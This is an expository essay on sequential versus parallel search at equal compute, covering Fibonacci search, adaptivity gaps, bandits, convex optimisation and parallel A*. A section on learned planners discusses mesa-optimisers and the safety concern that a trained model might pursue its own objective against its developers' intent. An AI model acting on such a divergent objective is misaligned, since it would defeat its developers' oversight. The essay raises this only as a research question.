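# Sequential and parallel search at equal compute, and what the difference means for learned planners

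## What is being compared, and in what units

In computer science, a search is a process that examines candidate solutions or plans and returns a good one. A chess program searches among moves, and an engineer who tests several wing shapes in a wind tunnel is searching among designs. An evaluation is one test of one candidate. In a sequential search, later evaluations may depend on the results of earlier ones, whereas in a parallel search the searcher chooses a whole set of evaluations before knowing any of their results.

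*Suggesting Cooking Recipes Through Simulation and Bayesian Optimization* (Garrido-Merchán and Albarca-Molina, 2018) treats writing a recipe as a search over ingredients, tools, cooking times and temperatures. Each evaluation takes time and labour, and the scores are noisy because taste is subjective. A simpler version has one variable. A baker wants the best oven temperature for a new loaf, between 150 °C and 239 °C, and has enough flour for ten test bakes. We assume that quality rises up to one best temperature and falls beyond it, and that she can rank any two loaves without error. She can bake the loaves one at a time, tasting each before choosing the next temperature, or she can choose all ten temperatures in advance and use ten ovens at once.

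Sequential and parallel search differ in whether the results of earlier trials inform later ones, regardless of when the trials run. For example, a baker with one oven who writes down ten temperatures on Monday and works through the list all week without tasting anything is running a parallel search.

The best plan for baking one loaf at a time uses the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each the sum of the two before it. The range is 89 degrees wide, and 89 is the eleventh Fibonacci number. The baker starts with 184 °C and 205 °C, which are 34 and 55 degrees above the bottom. If the 184 °C loaf is better, the best temperature cannot be above 205 °C, so she drops that part of the range. The remaining 55 degrees already include one tested temperature, and she bakes the third loaf at 171 °C. Each further bake cuts the range to the next Fibonacci number down, and after the tenth she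 knows the best temperature to within one degree. Avriel and Wilde, in *Optimality Proof for the Symmetric Fibonacci Search Technique*, prove that no other plan guarantees more. With *n* trials run one at a time, the widest range a searcher can be sure of narrowing to one unit is F(n+1) − F(n−1)·δ, where F(n) is the *n*th Fibonacci number and δ is the smallest gap at which two trials give distinguishable results. For ten trials that is 89 − 34δ, which is never more than 89.

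Baking all ten at once does much worse. Her best option is to set the ovens in five close pairs that divide the range into six equal parts. The better loaf in each pair shows which side of that pair the peak is on, so the ten results together narrow the peak to one part, about 15 degrees wide.

Many searches fall somewhere between. They proceed in rounds, where a round is one batch of evaluations run at the same time, whose results are then available for choosing the next batch. *Optimal Search for a Maximum with Sequences of Simultaneous Function Evaluations* gives the best plan for any number of rounds of equal size, with the Fibonacci plan at one end of the family and the single batch at the other. For ten bakes of half an hour each, with δ small enough to ignore, the arithmetic comes out like this:

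| Rounds | Bakes per round | Range shrinks by a factor of | Range left | Baking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 89 | 1 °C | 5 hours |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 2.8 °C | 2.5 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 7.4 °C | 1 hour |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 14.8 °C | 30 minutes |

*Minimax Optimization of Unimodal Functions by Variable Block Search* allows a different number of trials in each round, which lets the searcher match the plan more closely to the precision she needs and saves up to half the trials.

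All four plans in the table use up all the flour, so the table shows only one use of feedback, which is steering, or choosing what to try next. Feedback can also be used for stopping, which means ending the search once a good answer has turned up. The Fibonacci plan makes stopping early difficult because the baker has to know the number of bakes before she starts. The related golden section method shrinks the range to about 62% of its width with every new trial and, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Fibonacci method* entry notes, doesn't require choosing the number of trials in advance. An ideal searcher never loses by having feedback, since she can ignore it. How much she gains depends on the problem, and the oven is a favorable case because it has one dial, one peak and no noise.

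### Work and time

The claim that sequential search beats parallel search may mean either of two things. The work claim is that a search with feedback finds better answers for the same number of evaluations. The time claim is that some problems cannot be solved faster by adding processors. Distinguishing these claims requires two quantities, work and serial depth. Work is the total number of operations or evaluations, however they are arranged in time. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In the table, the work is ten bakes in every row, while the serial depth falls from ten bakes to one.

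The oven example supports the work claim but not the time claim. With 176 ovens, the baker can set 88 pairs at closely spaced temperatures, which divides the range into 89 parts. She then knows the best temperature to within a degree after half an hour instead of five hours, but she has baked 176 loaves instead of ten. Feedback saves a great deal of work here, but the baker can finish sooner without it by baking more loaves at once.

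Rule 110 illustrates the opposite case. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off, in which eight fixed rules determine every new row from the row above. Suppose the problem is to find whether a certain cell is on in the thousandth row. There are no candidates to choose among, so there is no choice for feedback to guide. But *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) classes the problem as inherently serial because, in general, the only efficient way to compute a late row is to compute the rows before it. Feedback also wouldn't help a search through ten starting rows whose answers were unrelated, although each evaluation would still take a thousand sequential steps.

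Liu and colleagues also use Sudoku as an example. Many easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because a solver can fill in their blanks independently.

"Hurry" has a fairly exact meaning in complexity theory, which is to solve a problem of size *n* in time polynomial in log(*n*), using a number of processors polynomial in *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, explains this with the problem of pairing off *n* men and *n* women, given a list of who is willing to date whom. For a million people of each sex, log(*n*) is about 20 (in base 2), so the waiting time for such a method grows very slowly as the problem grows. Researchers in the 1980s found fast parallel methods that relied on random bits, but it took until June 2026 for Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf to post a proof that the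 processors don't need randomness. That gap of about forty years is a reason for caution about calling a problem serial merely because nobody knows a good parallel method for it.

The time claim also assumes that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but Liu and colleagues do not prove it, and they note that it concerns the worst case. A fast parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or find approximate answers.

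### What "equal compute" can mean

To compare two searches at equal compute, somebody has to choose a unit. These are the common ones:

- **Evaluations.** Most of the theory counts these. It is a clean unit, but one evaluation can be almost anything. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) imagines a company designing a low-calorie cookie, which can perhaps calculate the calories but has to run a taste test with customers for each recipe. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), a candidate is a recipe for training a language model (a program that produces text): which data to use, in what shares, with which training settings. A statistical model of how recipes score guides the choice of the next one, and the search runs one recipe per round.
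- **Arithmetic operations**, which machine-learning papers report as FLOPs (floating-point operations). Liu and colleagues complain that the literature gives these as a single number, so that a wide, shallow computation and a narrow, deep one look the same.
- **Tokens**, the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Experimenters often give one long line of reasoning and many short ones the same token budget. Equal tokens are not quite equal arithmetic, though, because in most current models a token late in a long text costs more than an early one: the model has to look back over everything before it.
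- **Money.**
- **Processor-hours**, the number of processors multiplied by the hours for which the search occupies them, busy or idle.

The choice of unit can change which method wins. Suppose the baker rents a kitchen with ten ovens for $40 an hour, and each loaf takes $2 of ingredients. Ten bakes in turn cost $200 in rent and $20 in ingredients, and they narrow the range 89-fold. Three rounds of ten loaves cost $60 in rent and $60 in ingredients, and they narrow the range 216-fold, sixfold per round. Baking in turn is far better per loaf, but the batches are far better per dollar, because a baker who works in turn pays for nine unused ovens. The same is broadly true of graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks. A chip that works on one request at a time leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle, and the owner still pays for that capacity.

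The result of a search also needs a unit. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) measures optimisation by how many times a process halves the space of possibilities. By that measure, ten bakes done one after another achieve about 6.5 halvings and ten done at once achieve about 2.6, so the 15-fold difference in precision is roughly four halvings.

### Speed-up, efficiency and search overhead

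Speed-up is how many times faster a search runs on *p* processors than on one, and efficiency is that number divided by *p*. If 16 processors finish 4 times faster than a single processor, the speed-up is 4 and the efficiency is 4/16, or 25%. The parallel run uses four times as many processor-hours.

Part of the other 75% may be search overhead, the extra work a parallel search does compared with a sequential search for the same problem. Suppose one processor examines a million chess positions in 16 minutes, while 16 processors finish in 4 minutes but examine three million positions in total, because they start on lines of play that earlier results would have ruled out. The search overhead is two million positions. At the original rate, three million positions take 48 of the 64 processor-minutes used. The processors spent the remaining 16 waiting and passing messages.

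Serial depth can produce the same 25% efficiency with no search overhead. If a fifth of the job has to run step by step and the rest divides perfectly, Amdahl's law says that 16 processors take 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25 of the original time. That is a fourfold speedup on 16 processors, or 25% efficiency, and no number of processors will make the job more than five times faster. An efficiency figure alone therefore does not show whether a parallel search wasted evaluations or left processors idle during serial steps.

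In *Parallelism in alpha-beta search*, Finkel and Fishburn (1982) model alpha-beta search, a standard method for searching game trees, and predict a speed-up of at least the order of √*k* on *k* processors. For 16 processors, this suggests a speed-up of about 4, up to a constant factor. One of the methods in *Parallel Game-Tree Search with Conspiracy Numbers* ran 4.5 times faster on 10 processors, an efficiency of 45%, and lost time to slow traversal of the stored tree. At the University of Alberta, Popowich and a co-author built a parallel chess searcher with almost no search overhead, and thought communication delays were perhaps the greatest source of lost time in parallel systems.

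### Networks that might search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, usually arranged in layers. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs score well. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, which for a language model produces one token of text.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input makes the forward pass wider but not deeper. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next, so its serial depth grows with the length of the input.

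Chain of thought is the working a language model writes out before it answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute in a single forward pass. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so by writing out its working it can carry out a chain of dependent steps much longer than the number of layers it has.

In reinforcement learning, a network acts, for instance by playing a game, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, without anyone having to supply the right moves.

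A learned planner is a trained network that compares possible futures before acting, though nobody programmed it to. A Go program that combines a hand-written tree search with a network does not qualify on that ground, because the search sits outside the network. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that training did not set directly. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the base optimiser, the training process that produced it. Safety researchers worry about mesa-optimisers because a model could competently pursue its own objective in situations where that objective differs from what the developers intended. A learned planner is not automatically a mesa-optimiser, since a network might compare futures without having a stable objective. Researchers disagree about how strongly training favours learned planners or mesa-optimisers.

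Sequential search chooses each step using earlier results. If it finds more per unit of compute than parallel search, developers who want capable systems will build networks that can take many dependent steps, and training will tend to fill those steps with search. That would make learned planners, and perhaps mesa-optimisers, more likely. Both parts of this argument are open to doubt. The sequential advantage may be large, small or negative, depending on the problem, the hardware and how compute is measured. Even where it is large, developers may get it from a search they wrote themselves, or training may favour storing good answers if that takes fewer resources than searching for them. So the question is when sequential search finds more for the same compute, and whether that advantage makes networks more likely to plan internally.

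## Why feedback helps a search, and by how much

The usual case for sequential search is a dominance argument: the sequential searcher can do everything the parallel searcher can do, and more besides.

1. A parallel search is a list of evaluations that the searcher fixes in advance.
2. A sequential searcher can work through the same list one item at a time, ignoring every result until the end.
3. She then does the same work and gets the same answer.
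4. So the best sequential policy never does worse than the best fixed plan.

*An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing* (Huseynzade, 2025) applies this reasoning to programs that read data in batches. A program can read the items of a batch one by one with the same total number of reads, so extra rounds never make the best program worse. The adaptivity gap is the ratio of what the best sequential policy achieves to what the best fixed plan achieves with the same number of evaluations. The dominance argument shows that this ratio is at least 1, but not how large it is.

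The argument also depends on four assumptions. One is that an evaluation takes the same resources alone as in a batch, which was not true of the rented ovens. It also fails on modern processors, whose instructions can apply one operation to several numbers at once. In *k-Ary Search on Modern Processors*, Schlegel, Gemulla and Lehner use such instructions to make several comparisons per search step instead of one.

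This comparison does not count memory or planning. A sequential searcher has to store her results and work out what to do next, and a full set of instructions for her can be enormous. For 20 yes/no tests, a fixed plan is a list of 20 items, while a policy that covers every possible sequence of answers has about a million branches. In *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016) prefer fixed plans when the gap in performance is small, because they are easier to find and write down.

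Comparing sequential and parallel search at equal compute ignores how long each one takes. If a medical treatment takes a year to show its effect, testing it on 100 patients one after another takes a century.

Finally, the conclusion holds for the best sequential policy, but real searchers, including language models, can use feedback badly. A baker who trusts a single noisy tasting can rule out the half of the range that contains the best temperature. She would then have done better baking ten loaves at evenly spaced temperatures.

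### Stopping without steering

Suppose a search draws independent samples, each succeeding with probability *q*, and the searcher can recognise a success. Feedback then helps only by letting her stop early, because a failure gives her no information about where to look next. If she draws one sample at a time and stops at the first success, she needs 1/*q* samples on average.

When each sample has a *q* = 1% chance of success, the first success takes 100 samples on average. A fixed batch of 100 contains no success 37% of the time, and reaching 99% reliability takes a batch of 459. A searcher who draws one at a time, stopping at the first success or after 459 samples, gets the same reliability with about 99 samples on average, a reduction by a factor of 4.6. For small *q*, the factor is roughly ln(1/δ), where δ is the chance of failure she will accept. It grows slowly as δ shrinks, reaching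 only about 14 at one failure in a million.

She can get almost all of this saving in batches. If she draws ten samples at a time and checks after each batch, she uses about 105 samples on average instead of 100, and takes about 10 rounds instead of 100. Stopping matters more when some runs take far longer than others and she can abandon a slow run and restart.

Often nobody can recognise a success outright, but a scorer can rank the candidates. Best-of-N draws N independent answers and keeps the one the scorer ranks highest. However good the scorer is, best-of-N can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the N draws. If one draw produces it with probability π, at least one of N draws produces it with probability 1 − (1 − π)^N, which is never more than Nπ. So best-of-N raises the probability of any outcome at most N-fold. Counting each doubling as one bit, that is at most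 log₂ N bits of selection, or 10 bits for 1,024 samples and 20 bits for about a million. Each further bit requires twice as many samples.

The average effect is smaller than this ceiling. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression, log N, to bound how far best-of-N moves the distribution of answers, and shows that the actual shift is smaller by (N − 1)/N in natural-log units when each individual answer is rare. For large N the difference is about 1.4 bits, so best-of-1,024 moves the distribution by about 8.6 bits on average. A softer version of the method chooses among the samples at random, with weights that favour a target distribution. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that log N can be a very loose bound for this version. If the target is only 3 bits away from the original distribution, a million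 samples move it by about 3 bits, although log N would allow 20.

Stopping early also helps when each observation is noisy, but the saving is more limited. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and we want to know which. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, tracks how strongly the tosses favour one hypothesis over the other and stops when the evidence passes a threshold. For this coin, it stops when heads and tails differ by a set number. With a difference of 12, the test gives the wrong answer about 0.8% of the time and takes about 59 tosses on average. A fixed sample needs about 145 tosses for the same reliability. The ratio of the fixed sample size to the sequential test's average approaches four as the acceptable error shrinks.

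Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, study a more general problem, in which the experimenter also chooses among several kinds of test. She pays one unit for each observation and a penalty L for a wrong conclusion. For large L, the best cost grows in proportion to log L whether or not she uses feedback, but the multiplier differs. In their numerical example, with two hypotheses and two noisy instruments, the multipliers are:

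- at least 1.12 for a fixed sample with a fixed choice of instruments,
- 0.44 if she may stop when the evidence is strong enough,
- 0.34 if she may also choose each instrument in the light of earlier readings.

Stopping early therefore cuts the number of observations needed by at least 60%, and steering cuts what remains by about a quarter. In the limit of large L, a fixed sample always needs at least about twice as many observations as a test that can stop. Steering doesn't always help. For example, it adds nothing if one instrument is the most informative whichever hypothesis is true. It also doesn't improve the rate at which errors shrink when there are two hypotheses and a fixed number of observations. Where steering does help, it can be coarse. The paper's policy first finds the leading hypothesis and then switches to the instruments that best separate it from its rivals.

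### Where the gain from steering comes from

Ann thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,024, and Ben may ask whether it is above any number he names. If he asks one question at a time, he can halve the range each time and needs 10 questions. If he can ask *p* questions at once in each round, the best plan is to divide the range into *p* + 1 equal parts, then repeat within the part that contains the number (Snir, 1985, *On Parallel Searching*). With *n* possible thresholds, this takes log(*n* + 1)/log(*p* + 1) rounds. Here *n* is 1,023.

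| Questions per round | Rounds | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

No plan can beat this in the worst case. Any *p* thresholds divide the range into *p* + 1 parts, and the number may always be in the largest. Thirty-one processors therefore make the search only five times faster, an efficiency of 16%, and 52 of the 62 questions are search overhead. Even this speedup assumes that every processor receives the new range immediately. Snir proves that if only one processor at a time can read a given memory cell, the time needed to distribute the range cancels nearly all of the gain.

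Now suppose Ben may ask any yes/no question. Ann's number minus one is between 0 and 1,023, so he can find it by asking about each of its ten binary digits. He can write down all ten questions before she answers any of them. Feedback therefore doesn't reduce the number of questions he needs, whereas in the first game it cut the number from 1,023 to 10 with the same number of possibilities.

The difference comes from how much the questions overlap. A yes/no answer supplies at most one bit, and it supplies a full bit only when each answer fits half of the remaining possibilities. Each digit question splits the remaining numbers in half whatever the other digits are. A threshold question does so only if the threshold is in the middle of the remaining numbers, and Ben needs the earlier answers to know where that is. If he has to choose all his questions in advance, he needs every threshold because,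 for example, only "is it above 511?" distinguishes 511 from 512. Once he learns that the number is above 512, the questions about lower thresholds add no information.

A third version allows only questions of the form "is it exactly *x*?" *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) shows that finding one item among *n* then takes about *n*(*k* + 1)/(2*k*) questions on average when there are *k* rounds. For Ann's number, that is 1,024 questions in one round, 768 in two and about 512 when Ben asks one at a time. These figures assume that Ben must ask about the number before he gives it as his answer. A "no" rules out only one number, so steering is useless and stopping can at most halve the average number of questions.

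Feedback therefore helps when the best next evaluation depends on earlier results and no fixed set of evaluations works as well. The advantage depends as much on which evaluations are available as on what the searcher is looking for, so a better kind of evaluation may eliminate it.

The limit of log₂ N bits on best-of-N applies to methods that draw candidates from one distribution and return one of them. Other parallel searches can exceed it. In the game, ten threshold questions raise the probability of naming Ann's number from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a gain of 10 bits, whereas best-of-10 can gain at most 3.3. Ten digit questions, which are fixed in advance and so can be asked in parallel, also gain 10 bits.

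### Problems where a fixed plan is nearly as good

In stochastic probing, a searcher knows the chance that each item is good, but can find out whether it is only by testing it. An employer choosing which applicants to interview has roughly this problem. Gupta and colleagues study it for submodular objectives, where each new item adds less value the more the searcher already has. They prove that the adaptivity gap is a constant, however many items there are.

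Later results give exact values. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) puts the gap at 2 for objectives in which an extra item never does harm, even when there are rules about the order of testing. *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022) reports that the largest possible gap is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, under a simpler family of limits, which includes a cap on the number of tests. So an employer with 20 interview slots gains at most 58% by choosing each applicant after seeing the last one, rather than fixing the whole list in advance. Diminishing returns limit the gain, because a good applicant from the fixed list still adds something whatever the early interviews reveal.

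Without diminishing returns, the gap can grow. For example, a searcher enters a maze with ten junctions on every route. Each junction has 100 corridors, and each corridor has a 1% chance of containing a prize. She can look down all the corridors at a junction, but she must take one to reach the next junction, and she keeps only the prizes on her route. If she looks before choosing each corridor, she finds a prize at about 63% of junctions and collects about 6.3 on average. If she must choose in advance which ten junctions to look at, her planned route contains 0.1 prizes on average. She can leave it once to take a prize she sees in another corridor, but she hasn't looked at the junctions beyond that corridor, so she collects at most about 1.1 on average.

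Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, build a much more elaborate tree of this kind and show that the gap can reach about log² *n* for *n* items, ignoring smaller factors. Their adaptive searcher does well partly because it can make the most valuable choices first and fit the small ones around them. Still, log² *n* is modest given that the constraints may be almost anything and that a maze of ten junctions with 100 corridors each already has 10²⁰ routes.

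Some problems limit the gain from feedback in a different way. Suppose a tester has to decide whether a large network has some property by asking whether particular pairs of points are linked. *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (2026) cites a known result that a fixed plan can match any adaptive tester by asking at most about the square of the tester's number of questions. The property doesn't depend on how the points are labelled, so a random set of points works as well as a carefully chosen one. An adaptive tester who asks 100 questions touches at most 200 points, so a fixed plan can pick 200 at random and ask about all 19,900 pairs. This increase is large, but much smaller than the exponential one in Ben's first game.

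### Problems where a few rounds are enough

Feedback can greatly reduce the work required even when a program uses it only once. Byramji, Kane and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *On the Advantage of Adaptivity for Sampling with Cell Probes*. The task is to produce a random string of N bits with a particular pattern, where each output bit may depend on only a few cells of a long random table. Two looks at the table per output bit are enough if the first determines where to look second. A program that must choose all the cells in advance needs nearly N looks per output bit, up to logarithmic factors, even to come close to the right distribution.

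Finding a valley on a map is a more ordinary case. A searcher can measure the height of any cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and she wants to find a valley, meaning a cell that is no higher than its neighbours. To be sure of finding one in a single round, she has to measure essentially all million cells. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026) describes a two-round method. She first measures nine rows and nine columns, evenly spaced, which contain about 18,000 cells and divide the map into 100 blocks. She then measures only the blocks next to the lowest cell she has found, at most about 20,000 more cells. If that lowest cell isn't a valley, it has a lower neighbour inside one of those blocks. A downhill path from that neighbour can't cross the measured lines, because every cell on them is higher, so it must end at a valley inside the block. The two rounds together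 take at most about 38,000 measurements, about 26 times fewer than a single round.

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Her regret is how much less she wins than she would have won by always playing the best machine. If she fixes all *T* choices in advance, her regret grows in proportion to *T*, because she keeps playing bad machines to the end. With feedback after every play, a good strategy can keep regret to about √*T* even in the worst case. Over a million plays, the difference is on the order of a thousandfold.

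Doctors comparing treatments face the same problem, but often have to assign patients in batches and wait for results. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that a few batches are enough for two treatments, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends this to any number of treatments. With *T* patients, about log log *T* batches bring worst-case regret to within logarithmic factors of the best possible, and log log *T* is below five for a million patients. If the treatments differ by a fixed amount, fully sequential regret is much lower than √*T*, and matching it takes about log *T* batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method that uses *B* batches and whose regret in that case is at most about *T*^(1/*B*) times the sequential level. For a million patients, this factor is 100 with three batches, 10 with six and 2.7 with fourteen. Few batches suffice because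 a small difference between treatments takes many patients to detect but adds little regret per patient while it goes unnoticed. Each batch can therefore be much larger than the one before.

Results on submodular maximisation surprised researchers more. An example of the task is choosing 50 sensor sites out of *n*, where sensors close together cover much of the same ground. The obvious method adds the best remaining site at every step and reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. The value of each site depends on those already chosen, so the method looks inherently sequential, and it can take around *n* rounds when there are many sites to choose. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) recounts how Balkanski and Singer found a method that guarantees nearly a third of the optimum in about log *n* rounds. Ene and Nguyễn (2018),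 in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, then got within ε of the 63% in about (log *n*)/ε² rounds, with a total number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than *n*. Diminishing returns help here too, because a site that adds too little now cannot add more later, so the method can discard many sites at once.

The number of rounds is small mainly for very large problems. With a million sites and ε at 0.1, (log *n*)/ε² is about 1,400 before any constant factor. The number also can't fall much further without loss. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) proves that on some problems, any method with *r* rounds, where *r* is less than a third of log₂ *n*, falls short of the 63% by an amount of order 1/*r*.

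### Problems where the rounds are hard to remove

Huseynzade's paper is about pointer chasing, the purest case of a step-by-step search. In an example with ten tables of 1,000 entries each, the entry read in one table gives the position to look up in the next. With ten rounds, the search takes ten reads. With nine, the program has to read one whole table before it knows which entry it needs, which brings the total to 1,009 reads. With only one round, it needs 9,001. In general, searching *k* tables of *m* entries in *d* rounds takes exactly (*k* − *d*)*m* + *d* reads, so each round removed adds *m* − 1 reads. Huseynzade used the program Lean to check the proof.

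Something like pointer chasing also occurs in convex optimisation. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill never leads to a false bottom. The searcher chooses a point in *d* dimensions and learns the function's height and slope there. Gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill. If the slope is never steeper than 1 and the bottom is within distance 1 of the start, it gets within ε of the lowest height after about 1/ε² steps. For a function with creases, no sequential method does better in general until the number of steps approaches *d*.

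In 1994 Arkadi Nemirovski asked whether querying many points at once could reduce the number of rounds a search needs. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that it cannot for up to about *d*^(1/3) rounds, even if the number of queries per round is any fixed power of *d*. They had rediscovered a construction that Nemirovski had used with a different measure of distance. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended the result to about √*d* rounds.

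The construction hides a list of random directions, and the searcher has to move against all of them to get near the bottom. The height at any point is the largest of several terms, one per direction. Each term is how far the point lies along its direction, minus a small penalty that increases down the list. A query tells her only about the largest term. In a space of many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it, so the terms for undiscovered directions are all close to zero. The penalties then ensure that the only new direction she can discover in a round is the next one on the list, even if she queries a billion points. Bubeck and colleagues add a steep "wall" that hides the directions from any query far from the centre, which lets them use smaller penalties and a longer list.

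Feedback greatly reduces the number of queries a search needs. Balkanski and Singer cite a proof that a search with only one round, and so no feedback, needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension to get even a rough answer. Whether the search must also proceed one query at a time depends on the accuracy required. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Jambulapati, Sidford and Tian, 2024) compares the known methods. With a million dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent takes about 100 steps to reach an accuracy of 0.1, and highly parallel methods need about as many rounds. For an accuracy of 0.001, gradient descent takes about a million steps, but parallel methods need only 10,000 rounds. The first method to achieve this, by Bubeck and colleagues, used about 10¹⁶ queries. Newer ones use about a million,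 roughly the same as gradient descent, in a hundredth as many rounds.

Similar limits hold in other settings. Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries*, prove lower bounds on the number of rounds for other measures of distance. For nonconvex functions, where the goal is to find a nearly flat point, *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) cites earlier results that making many queries per round doesn't reduce the order of the number of rounds needed for smooth functions in high dimension. It also proves matching parallel bounds for a class of functions with creases. All of these bounds are for worst-case functions, constructed so that queries reveal information as late as possible. Balkanski and Singer point out that parallel queries help when the function is a sum of many parts,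 such as a model's error summed over training examples, or when there are few dimensions, as with the baker's single dial.

The table collects the results. The "rounds" column gives roughly how many rounds are enough to get most of the gain. Formulas in that column omit constant factors.

| Problem | Gain from feedback | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples with *q* = 1%, 99% reliability | 4.6-fold, all from stopping | About 10 on average, in batches of ten |
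| Telling a 60% coin from a 40% coin | About 2.5-fold, all from stopping | 59 on average, one toss at a time |
| Guessing 1 of 1,024, "is it above *x*?" | 1,023 questions fall to 10 | 10, or 5 with 15 questions |
| Guessing 1 of 1,024, any yes/no question | None | 1 |
| Guessing 1 of 1,024, "is it exactly *x*?" | At most twofold, all from stopping | 2 for half the saving |
| Stochastic probing with diminishing returns | At most twofold | 1 comes within that factor |
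| Stochastic probing with general constraints | Up to about log² *n* | One per junction in the maze |
| Finding a valley on a 1,000 × 1,000 map | 26-fold | 2 |
| Bandits with *T* plays, worst case | Regret falls from order *T* to about √*T* | log log *T* |
| Submodular maximisation | Coverage within ε of 63% of the optimum | (log *n*)/ε² |
| Pointer chasing, ten tables of 1,000 | 9,001 reads fall to 10 | All 10 |
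| Convex functions with creases, *d* dimensions | Exponential in *d* | 1/ε² for rough answers, fewer than gradient descent for finer ones |

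## Best-first search and alpha-beta pruning

Route planners and chess programs both search through possible paths. Each step allows several more, so the number of paths soon exceeds what any computer can follow. Two classic algorithms, A* and alpha-beta, use the results of early branches to skip later ones. Researchers have run both on many processors since at least the 1980s, so there are good measurements of how much work a search wastes when processors start on branches before those results arrive.

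### A* on a small map

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the cheapest path from a start to a goal. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route from S to G, and the map has nine one-way roads, with these lengths in kilometres:

- from S: to A 3, to B 2, to C 5
- onwards: A to D 3, B to E 5, C to F 3
- into G: from D 4, from E 6, from F 6

The program also has an estimate of the remaining distance from each town to G, such as the straight-line distance. The estimates are 8 for S, 6 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C, 3 for D, 5 for E and 5 for F.

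For each town it reaches, A* adds the distance so far, *g*, to the estimated distance remaining, *h*. The total, *f* = *g* + *h*, estimates the length of the best route through that town. A* keeps an open list of towns it has reached but not yet expanded. At each step it expands the town with the lowest *f*, which means finding every town one road further on.

| Step | Town expanded | Open list afterwards, with totals |
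|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (0 + 8 = 8) | B 8, A 9, C 12 |
| 2 | B (2 + 6 = 8) | A 9, C 12, E 12 |
| 3 | A (3 + 6 = 9) | D 9, C 12, E 12 |
| 4 | D (6 + 3 = 9) | G 10, C 12, E 12 |

G now has the lowest total, so the search ends with the route S–A–D–G, which is 10 km long. The estimates never exceed the true distances, so any route through C or E must be at least 12 km long. The program never expands either town, and it never reaches F.

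Any search with the same guarantee must expand B, even though B isn't on the best route. Dechter and Pearl proved this in 1985 in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**. Suppose another program finds the 10 km route without expanding B. Now add a 6.5 km road from B straight to G. The program never looks at the roads out of B, so it still returns the 10 km route, although the best one is now 8.5 km. The estimate of 6 km for B doesn't exceed the true distance to G on either map, so the program could not have used it to rule out the new road.

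In general, a search that guarantees finding the cheapest path must expand every node (here, a town) reachable by a path on which all the totals are below the optimal cost. On this map, those are S, B, A and D, the same four nodes that A* expands. In other problems, A* may also expand nodes whose total equals the optimal cost, depending on how it breaks ties.

The proof requires consistent estimates, meaning that the estimate never falls by more than the length of the road just driven. Dechter and Pearl give a counterexample in which the estimates are never too high but are not consistent. A road of length 1 leads from a node with an estimate of 20 to a node with an estimate of 1, so the second node must be at least 19 from the goal. A program that makes this inference can skip the second node and everything beyond it, whereas A* uses the estimate of 1 unchanged. Except in some special cases,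 any program that saves work in this way also has to expand a node that A* avoids. The result covers only searches that work forwards from the start. *Sufficient Conditions for Node Expansion in Bidirectional Heuristic Search* gives the corresponding conditions for searches that work from both ends.

### Sharing A* among processors

Suppose three processors search the same map, and in each round they expand the three best towns on the open list. In the first round the list holds only S. In the second they expand B, A and C, and in the third D, E and F. They finish in three rounds, compared with four steps for sequential search, but they expand seven towns instead of four. C, E and F are search overhead, and the efficiency is 44%.

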